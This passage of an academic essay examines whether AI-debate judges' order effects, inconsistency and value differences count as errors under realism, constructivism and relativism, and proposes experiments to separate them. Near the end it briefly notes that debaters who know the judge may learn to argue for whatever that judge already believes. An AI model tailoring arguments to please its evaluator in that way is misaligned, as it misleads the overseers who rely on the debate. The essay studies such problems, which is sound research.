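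*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises a similar problem for the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of them would value. The idealized version might know every relevant fact, but its values could still depend on the order in which it learned those facts. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would be glad of the change afterward, but that doesn't show whether the novel had taught them something or brainwashed them. For the same reason, a judge's approval of the values they hold after a debate is weak evidence that the debate taught them something.

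Which views can use this excuse depends on whose values count:

- **Moral realism** can't use it, because new values don't change facts that are independent of them. If the question has a definite answer, one of the verdicts is still false.
- **Humean constructivism** can use it if the question is what the judge would have reason to do in the doctor's place. If the question is what this doctor has reason to do, the debate hasn't changed the values that matter.
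- **Speaker relativism and Kölbel's view** can use it if the judge has adopted a new standard or perspective. Group relativism usually can't, because one judge's change of heart doesn't change the group's standard. On MacFarlane's view, the judge must now call the earlier verdict inaccurate.

A change in the judges' values should affect more than one verdict. Experimenters could give two similar groups the arguments in opposite orders and then ask both about other cases of medical confidentiality, some right away and some a week later. If the groups disagree only about the sister, the order probably changed their verdicts without changing their values.

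This excuse is hard to apply to the AI judges in existing experiments. They read the arguments in each order with no memory of the other, so a lasting change of values can't explain why their verdicts differed. At most, the arguments changed something in the judges for a single reading.

Under the views that can excuse such a verdict, the judge may be right both times. The protocol is harder to defend, because a developer who wanted to know what the judge valued has learned only what the judge valued after hearing the arguments in one order, and the reverse order would have given a different answer.

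### When a new order brings new arguments

In a sequential debate, changing who speaks first changes what the debaters say. The judge then has different evidence and may reasonably reach a different verdict.

The handwritten digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows this effect without any bias in how the judge reads. The judge saw only the final set of pixels, not their order, so speaking order could affect the verdict only by changing which pixels the debaters chose.

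| Pixels revealed | Did the liar have to name a false digit in advance? | Honest debater's wins when moving first | Honest debater's wins when moving second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving second helped the honest debater by 14 to 17 points when the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer, but by only about 3 points when it did. The rules of the debate can therefore cause part of an order effect, and better rules can reduce it.

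On all three views, a judge with different evidence can reasonably reach a different verdict. But a reasonable verdict can still be false. If the doctor question has one answer for this judge, and the judge's values haven't changed, one of the two verdicts is wrong even if the judge weighed both debates perfectly.

The protocol has also failed on this question, because one path through the tree of arguments was supposed to be good evidence about the rest of the tree, and another path led to the opposite verdict.

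The same text can give a judge different evidence depending on its order, because what someone reads first affects what they think of next. Kelly discusses a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies. Afterward, they disagreed more. Each side had looked more closely at the studies that went against it and found problems that were often real.

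Kelly argues that someone who finds a real flaw in a study has a good reason to reject it, even if they looked for flaws only because they disliked the conclusion. Thinking of a plausible alternative can also be a good reason to become less confident in an explanation. He therefore counts the alternatives a person has thought of as part of their evidence in a broad sense. Two people who read the same studies in different orders may think of different alternatives, so they can reasonably disagree without violating the commutativity principle.

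In the doctor case, a judge who reads the argument for silence first may examine the argument for telling more critically, and might notice that the doctor could encourage the sister to get a general checkup without revealing anything about the patient. A judge who reads the argument for telling first might never look for that option, but might notice that doctors could warn new patients about the limits of confidentiality.

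Experimenters could test this explanation by asking a judge to write down every objection they think of during each reading, then showing them both lists and asking them to decide again. If missing objections caused the change, the judge should now reach the same verdict whichever list comes first. After a sequential debate, the judge could read both transcripts together. If the verdict still changes with the order when the judge can see all the material, missing evidence doesn't explain the change.

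### When a judge favors what came first or last

A judge might defend the order effect by saying that they trust whatever they hear first. Kelly considers an argument for this, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has good evidence that the death penalty deters murder. If it does, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading, and ignoring misleading evidence seems sensible.

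Kelly accepts a solution from Gilbert Harman. Once the contrary evidence arrives, the person may no longer be justified in believing that the death penalty deters murder. If so, they have also lost their reason for calling the new evidence misleading. Kelly also thinks it is a mistake to give later evidence less weight just because it conflicts with an earlier belief, since the result would still depend on which evidence came first.

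Some rules that look fair give extra weight to what came last. *The commutativity of evidence* examines the idea that people should move toward the opinion of an equally capable person who disagrees with them. Suppose a judge is 50% confident that the doctor may tell the sister, and moves halfway toward each of two equally trusted advisers in turn, one 90% confident and the other 10% confident. Hearing the 90% adviser first takes the judge to 70% and then down to 40%. Hearing the 10% adviser first takes the judge to 30% and then up to 60%, so the order determines which side of the question the judge ends up on.

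*The commutativity of evidence* treats this result as a problem for the rule, not a reason to accept order effects. The judge could avoid it by averaging all three opinions at once, which gives 50% in either order.

People sometimes endorse giving weight to what came first. For example, many courts have to follow earlier decisions on the same subject, which other people may have relied on. But that rule doesn't require a court to side with whichever lawyer speaks first.

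For a realist, a judge's preference for the first argument can't make both verdicts true. A constructivist has slightly more room to excuse a verdict that depends on order, because someone with values as unusual as those of Guardo's Shannon might have reason to trust whatever they heard first.

Even so, this would only make it reasonable for the judge to believe each verdict. What the doctor has reason to do would still depend on the doctor's values. For both verdicts to be true, the question would have to be about the judge's own reasons, and the judge would have to care about the order of arguments when deciding how to act, not just what to believe. A relativist would likewise need a moral standard that made the order of arguments relevant to what is right. Both cases seem possible but very unlikely.

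Someone who really followed such a rule could describe it in advance, and their verdicts would keep changing in the same direction. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.1 don't fit this pattern. GPT-5-nano's verdicts changed in both directions about equally, and DeepSeek-V3.1's favored position depended on the page layout.

If experimenters did find a judge with such a rule, the rule might excuse that judge, unless the judge had been told to choose the better argument. The rule wouldn't excuse the protocol, because the verdict would still depend on the order the experimenters chose.

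### A blameless judge and a faulty protocol

A judge who doesn't know about an order effect may still be reasonable. Kelly imagines someone whose only source of information about a man named Leopold passes on everything bad about him and leaves out everything good. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn about the omissions, but keeping the same opinion after that is unreasonable. Kelly is less sure when the bias comes from a person's own way of thinking, as an order effect does, but still concludes that people can be reasonable while completely unaware of such a bias.

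But even if every judge is blameless, the protocol can be unreliable. Suppose a developer collects one verdict on each of 100 moral questions and always prints the argument for "no" first. If 20 verdicts would have been different in the other order, 20 of the answers used to train the AI system depend on which argument was printed first. The developer could instead collect verdicts in both orders and mark those 20 questions as unsettled.

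Carlsmith similarly suggests that even if a person's idealized selves disagree about a lot, the person can treat something as a mistake if nearly all of them reject it. Verdicts that stay the same in both orders could still be wrong, but they don't depend on which argument the judge read first.

To find out whether a judge has an excuse, experimenters could show the judge both verdicts and ask for an explanation. The judge might say that the question was too close to call, that the second reading brought up something new, or that the debate had changed what they cared about. Experimenters could test each of these explanations. But the judge might instead say that nothing relevant had changed and that the order shouldn't have mattered.

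If that is true, the judge made an error according to all of these views. For a realist, the judge responded to something irrelevant to the moral facts. For a relativist, the judge misapplied their own standard. For a constructivist, if the question was about the judge's own reasons, a verdict that rests on the order of the arguments fails Street's scrutiny test. If the question was about the doctor's reasons, the judge let something irrelevant to her values decide the verdict. Even if the question has no definite answer, the judge erred by giving one on a basis they reject.

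Experimenters can't just take the judge's word for it, though. People may say that order shouldn't matter because they think the experimenter wants to hear it. The judge may also be tempted to stand by whichever verdict the experimenter shows first, so the experimenter should vary the order of the verdicts.

A protocol could also let judges correct themselves by showing them both of their verdicts before recording a final one. If they still can't settle on an answer, the protocol could record no verdict.

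## How could an experiment tell error from a difference in values?

Suppose 100 judges each read the doctor debate once, and 55 say no and 45 say yes. The judges might belong to two camps, each of which would vote the same way every time. They might all be undecided and answer almost at random. Or many might think the question has no definite answer and pick a side only because they have to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that one-off, anonymous choices between two options can't distinguish these possibilities. Their proof is about people comparing two AI responses, but the same reasoning applies to judges choosing between two debaters.

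Asking the same judges again would show how much of their disagreement lasts, and letting them decline to choose would show when they consider the two sides tied. Lasting disagreement may still come from error, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. To separate lasting errors from differences in values, experimenters also need a measure of each judge's values and some questions with known answers.

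### Designing the experiment

The experimenters recruit 100 judges and prepare 16 debates. Eight are about moral questions in medical confidentiality, including the doctor case, and eight are about medical facts with known answers. Both sides submit their arguments at the same time. Each moral question states whose values should settle it, because that affects which verdicts can be correct.

A few weeks before the debates, the judges fill in a questionnaire about how they rank confidentiality against preventing harm, which exceptions they accept, and how many patients they think would stop confiding in doctors who broke confidences. Age or gender would be a poor substitute for asking judges about their values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral judgments about "canceling", found no statistically significant link between annotators' moral profiles and such traits.

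The judges then attend three sessions, three weeks apart. They read each debate once per session, twice in one order and once in the reverse order. A random half of the judges get the reversed version in the second session and the rest get it in the third, so reversed readings don't always come later than repeated ones.

The delay makes it harder for judges to repeat an answer from memory. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) estimates that temporary variation makes up at least 20% of a person's own error when they guess twice in a row, and at least 49% when the guesses are three weeks apart. Judges who reread a debate after ten minutes would therefore probably look more consistent than they are.

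Judges may remember some cases too well even after three weeks. For those, the experimenters could use a matched case, with a brother in place of the sister and a different disease that carries the same risk. A judge might notice a relevant difference between the two cases, so other people should first confirm that both should get the same answer. AI judges don't need a delay, because they can read each version in a fresh session.

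On the moral debates, judges can answer yes, no or "there is no definite answer". The experimenters record a change from yes to no separately from a change between yes and "no definite answer", because only the first is an outright reversal. Zarei and colleagues treated changes involving ties the same way.

The factual debates are a control, because any lasting disagreement about them must involve an error. If the two groups of judges are equally accurate on the factual debates, a gap between their verdicts on the moral ones probably doesn't come from one group being worse at following arguments. If order changes as many factual verdicts as moral ones, the order effect probably reflects a general reading habit and isn't a sign that the moral questions lack answers.

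Carro and colleagues used parts of this design in their 2026 science debates, but each person judged only one debate, so nobody could measure a person's consistency. In one version, judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, a change small enough to be due to chance. A similar test in the moral debates could show whether an argument had changed a judge's general outlook or only one verdict.

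### Dividing up the disagreement

In the doctor case, half of all pairs of judges disagree. Among judges who put confidentiality first, 18% of pairs disagree, and among those who put preventing harm first, 33% do. The average within the groups is about 25.5%.

Suppose that in the repeated readings, a judge changes their verdict 8% of the time when the order stays the same and 20% of the time when it is reversed. Suppose also that the changes in each direction cancel out within each group, so the groups' totals stay the same.

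Now suppose one judge reads a debate twice, each time in an order chosen at random. Half the time the orders match, and the verdicts differ in 8% of cases. When the orders don't match, the verdicts differ in 20% of cases. The average is 14%, so varying the order adds 6 points to the 8% inconsistency the judge shows when the order stays the same. The table continues in the same way with pairs of different judges.

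| Two verdicts from | Chance that they differ | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge, same order | 8% | Plain inconsistency: 8 points |
| The same judge, random orders | 14% | Order effects: 6 points |
| Two judges in the same group | 25.5% | Stable differences between individuals: 11.5 points |
| Any two judges | 50% | Stable differences between the groups: 24.5 points |

Lasting differences between judges account for 36 of the 50 points, and changes within a judge account for the other 14. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in general, the lasting part equals how often two people disagree minus how often one person disagrees with themselves. The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent once that person's lasting views are accounted for. Judges who remember their first verdict break this assumption. Their answers match too often, which makes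 the lasting part look larger than it is.

If two judges from different groups disagree about the facts no more often than two from the same group, the questionnaire isn't just sorting good judges from bad ones. The 24.5 points then probably reflect the priorities the questionnaire measured, or beliefs that go with them. The experimenters can check for such beliefs by comparing judges who gave the same estimate of how many patients would stop confiding.

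The experiment uses several debates because one would give only rough figures. If 8 of 100 judges change their verdict on rereading, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%. If each judge read each debate only once, there would be no figure for the first row. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges that score a benchmark in a single run, and uses three runs.

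### Noise in courts and insurance companies

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) is about variability in professional judgments, such as different sentences for the same crime. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein describe a sentencing study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

They divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is a difference in judges' averages, as when one judge is tougher than another overall. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when a generally tough judge is lenient toward young offenders. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions from one day to another, perhaps because the judge is tired or in a bad mood.

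*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, gives the formula for combining them:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise here includes occasion noise. If level noise in sentencing were three months and pattern noise four months, system noise would be five months.

The eight moral debates would let experimenters make the same division. A judge who favors disclosure in seven of the eight cases, when most judges favor it in four, adds to level noise. A judge who usually protects secrets but makes an exception for close relatives adds to pattern noise. A judge who is simply inconsistent adds to occasion noise. Order effects are closest to this last kind, because the order is an irrelevant feature of one reading.

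With pattern noise, no single judge is the strictest on every item. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found this in four AI models asked to judge what an automated checker could verify. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear material, but on regulatory text their agreement beyond chance fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Each model was more cautious than the others on some items and less cautious on others, so an experimenter couldn't ensure caution on every item by choosing one model.

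Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes. They still count it as noise, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. A court or an insurance company has already decided that its employees should reach the same answer. But realists and relativists disagree about whether everyone should reach the same answer to a moral question, so calling the variation "noise" would assume that the realists are right.

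### Generalizability theory and AI judges

Researchers in educational testing have long used generalizability theory to divide the variation in scores by source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to AI judges. A score is the sum of an overall average, the effects of the thing being scored, the model and the wording of the prompt, the interactions between these effects, and a remainder that changes from run to run. The researcher estimates how much each part varies and works out how reliable a score would be with more models, prompts or runs. The doctor table is a simple version of this calculation, because when yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the chance that two random verdicts differ is twice their variance.

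Kishore illustrates the method with simulated scores from three models, each using four wordings of the same instructions. Each combination of model and wording was consistent when it scored the same text again, with agreement of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Running one combination five times raised reliability to 0.78, while using two models with two wordings each, four runs in total, raised it to 0.88.

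Whether a difference between models counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to know. With all three models and four wordings, reliability is 0.93 if the scores are supposed to show what any capable model would say, and 0.98 if they only have to show what these three models say, because disagreement between the models is then part of what the researcher is measuring. Debate experimenters face a similar choice, which no statistical method can settle. Differences between judges are error if the experimenters want one answer for everyone, but part of the result if they are asking what each judge's own values imply.

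*CyclicJudge* (2026) broke down the variation in scores that AI judges gave to answers from five models. Consistent differences in the judges' generosity accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation, depending on which model wrote the answers.

The closest application to moral questions is *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which put 20 moral dilemmas to ten AI models over 1.35 million trials, without any debate. The models rated each course of action on several scales and also answered yes-or-no questions. Huang varied whether the question asked if they approved of the action or if they opposed it, and which answer came first.

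The ratings were fairly stable, with reliability between 0.79 and 0.97 across different versions of the scales. Gemini 3 Flash consistently ranked the dilemmas differently from the other models, which suggests a lasting difference in its moral stance. The yes-or-no answers depended much more on the form of the question. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the action. Its bias toward the word "no" was 0.70, where 1 is the largest possible bias, and its bias toward whichever answer came last was 0.21.

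Reversing the printed order would have revealed only the smaller of those two biases. Experimenters should therefore reverse the question as well as the order. They could also let judges write their verdicts in their own words. When Huang's models did this, two other AI models classified the answers and agreed on 99.3% of them.

### Removing inconsistency from disagreement

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much people really disagree about which online comments are toxic. It defines a person's "primary label" for a comment as the one they would choose most often if they answered many times with no memory of earlier answers. Any other label from that person is a slip. The method estimates how often people slip and then removes the slips from the overall split in labels.

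If a person slips with probability *p*, two of their answers differ whenever exactly one is a slip. The rate at which people disagree with themselves, *r*, is therefore:

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2

With two possible answers, the share of people whose usual answer is yes is then:

(observed share of yes − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*)

In the doctor case, a judge's verdicts on two readings in random orders differ 14% of the time, which gives *p* = 7.6%. After the correction, the share who say yes falls from 10% to about 3% among judges who put confidentiality first, and rises from 80% to about 85% among those who put preventing harm first. Slips could explain most of the dissent in the first group, but most of the dissent in the second seems to remain. The panel as a whole is still split 56 to 44.

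The calculation for the doctor case assumes that all the judges slip equally often. Gordon and colleagues relax this assumption by estimating separate slip rates for more and less divisive comments. Their toxicity dataset contained 100,696 repeated labels, and the average slip rate was about 12%. An AI classifier that scored 0.97 against the majority's labels scored only 0.73 against individuals' estimated primary labels, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

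The correction removes more disagreement in some tasks than in others. Gordon and colleagues calculated how often a classifier that always gave the most popular answer would agree with individual people. For labels of adult content on web pages, the correction raised this figure only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so nearly all the disagreement was lasting. For ratings of whether articles were credible, the correction raised it from 49.1% to 62.6%.

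A primary label is only a person's usual answer, and it may be wrong. Gordon and colleagues also concede that a fact checker who changes their answer may not have made a mistake, since different parts of an article can support different answers. A judge who says yes 55% of the time may be torn between two values, and the correction would hide this by recording only a yes.

### How each view interprets the results

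In the table below, "failure" means that at least one of the differing verdicts is wrong, assuming the question has a definite answer by whatever standard applies.

| Part of the disagreement | Moral realism | Humean constructivism | Moral relativism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between groups (24.5 points) | Failure, unless the question asked for each judge's own values | Depends: failure if the question was about this doctor's reasons, permitted if it was about each judge's own | Depends: permitted if each group's own standard counts, failure if the question named one community's standard |
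| Stable differences between individuals in a group (11.5 points) | Failure, with the same exception | Depends: failure for the doctor's reasons, permitted for the judges' own if their values differ | Depends: permitted if each person's own standard counts, failure if the group shares one |
| Order effects (6 points) | Failure | Failure, unless the arguments changed the values the question was about | Failure, unless the arguments changed the standard that counts |
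| Plain inconsistency (8 points) | Failure | Failure, unless those values changed between readings | Failure, unless that standard changed between readings |

"Permitted" doesn't mean every verdict is right, since a judge can misapply their own values in the same way every time. The last column fits speaker relativism, group relativism and Kölbel's view. On MacFarlane's view, an observer would still count one side of every disagreement as inaccurate.

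The three views largely agree about the 14 points that come from changes within a judge. A developer can try to reduce those without first settling what makes a moral claim true.

### Ways the experiment could mislead

The experimenters have to measure the judges' values separately from their verdicts. If they sorted the 100 judges by how they voted on the doctor case, "values" would explain all of the disagreement, because everyone in each group would have voted the same way. Sorting them by their votes on the other seven moral debates would be better, but it would show only that the judges are predictable, and prejudice can make a judge predictable too.

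A label such as "puts confidentiality first" can also hide a bias. Suppose some of these judges protect the secret when the patient has a name like theirs and disclose it otherwise. An experiment would reveal this if it gave different judges different names for the patient, as in the debate over job applicants.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's inconsistency varied by degree, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Any cutoff for dropping the most inconsistent judges would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, and it might exclude people who waver because the question is hard.

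A difference between judges that persists when they repeat their judgments may still come from error. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports an AI annotator that repeated its own judgments more reliably than human annotators did, but cautions that reproducible judgments aren't necessarily valid. To make the same point, Kishore simulated scores in which AI models rewarded longer answers more than human raters did. The usual tests of reliability and agreement with humans still gave good results. The flaw appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of the answers.

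The factual debates can't rule out a lasting moral error. A realist can say that one group of judges assesses medical evidence very well but fails to see how much the sister's health matters. To test this, the experimenters would need a moral question whose answer everyone accepts. They could ask whether a doctor may sell a patient's secrets for fun, but success on such an easy question would be weak evidence of skill on hard ones. The experiment can therefore show that 24.5 points of disagreement follow the judges' priorities, but not whether one of those priorities is mistaken.

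### Rawls's test of stable judgments

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls proposed a way to select trustworthy moral judgments without first settling what makes them true. He argued that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and decisions, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist or whether emotions cause moral judgments.

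Rawls starts with competent judges, who have at least normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider their opinions, and can imagine each person's interests as if those interests were their own. He refuses to define competence by the verdicts a judge gives. He wants to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them, and this would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent. Debate experimenters should likewise choose their judges before seeing how they vote.

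Rawls then selects the judgments most likely to be right. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges generally give the same judgment on similar cases at different times. If their judgments change from one day to the next, or they disagree with each other, he doesn't count any of their judgments.

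The doctor case would fail this test because its judges split 55 to 45, and because it is invented and Rawls admits only real conflicts of interest. He requires agreement because it seems unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it. A relativist could reply that this is true only if the judges share a standard. If they don't, it would make more sense to apply the stability test within each group. After the correction for slips, about 97% of the judges who put confidentiality first usually say no, so that group might pass.

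### What a system learns from divided judges

Suppose a developer trains an AI system on the doctor question, and one judge picked at random from the panel decides each debate. Answering "no" wins 55% of the time, so the system learns to say "no". It will say this even to a user who puts preventing harm first, although 80% of the judges with that priority said "yes". If the developer had recruited 40 judges who put confidentiality first and 60 who put preventing harm first, "yes" would have won 52% of the time and the system would have learned to say "yes". If the debaters know who is judging, they may learn to argue for whatever that judge already believes.

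Saravanan and colleagues describe three ways to respond to disagreement: average it out, give different people different answers, or ask for more information. Averaging suits plain inconsistency, and it suits order effects if the developer collects verdicts in both orders. Different answers for different people make sense if the question is about each person's own values. If many judges say there is no definite answer, the developer should find out why before rewarding either side.

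A system that gives people different answers to suit their values will also adapt to their prejudices. A moral realist would also object that it tells some users something false. The size of the lasting disagreement can't settle whether a system should give different answers, and Saravanan and colleagues don't suggest that every lasting disagreement should be preserved.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell don't expect an aligned system to know the answer to every question. If a question depends on disagreements between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They admit that this isn't always possible. For example, a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve one way or the other at once. But they think that in the long run the system can usually fall back safely on doing nothing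 while people gather more information.

In the doctor case, a system could suggest that the doctor talk to the patient again, explain what the sister stands to lose, and offer to help break the news. Judges on both sides could accept that as a first step. But if the patient still refuses and the sister needs treatment soon, waiting means siding with the judges who said the doctor should stay silent.
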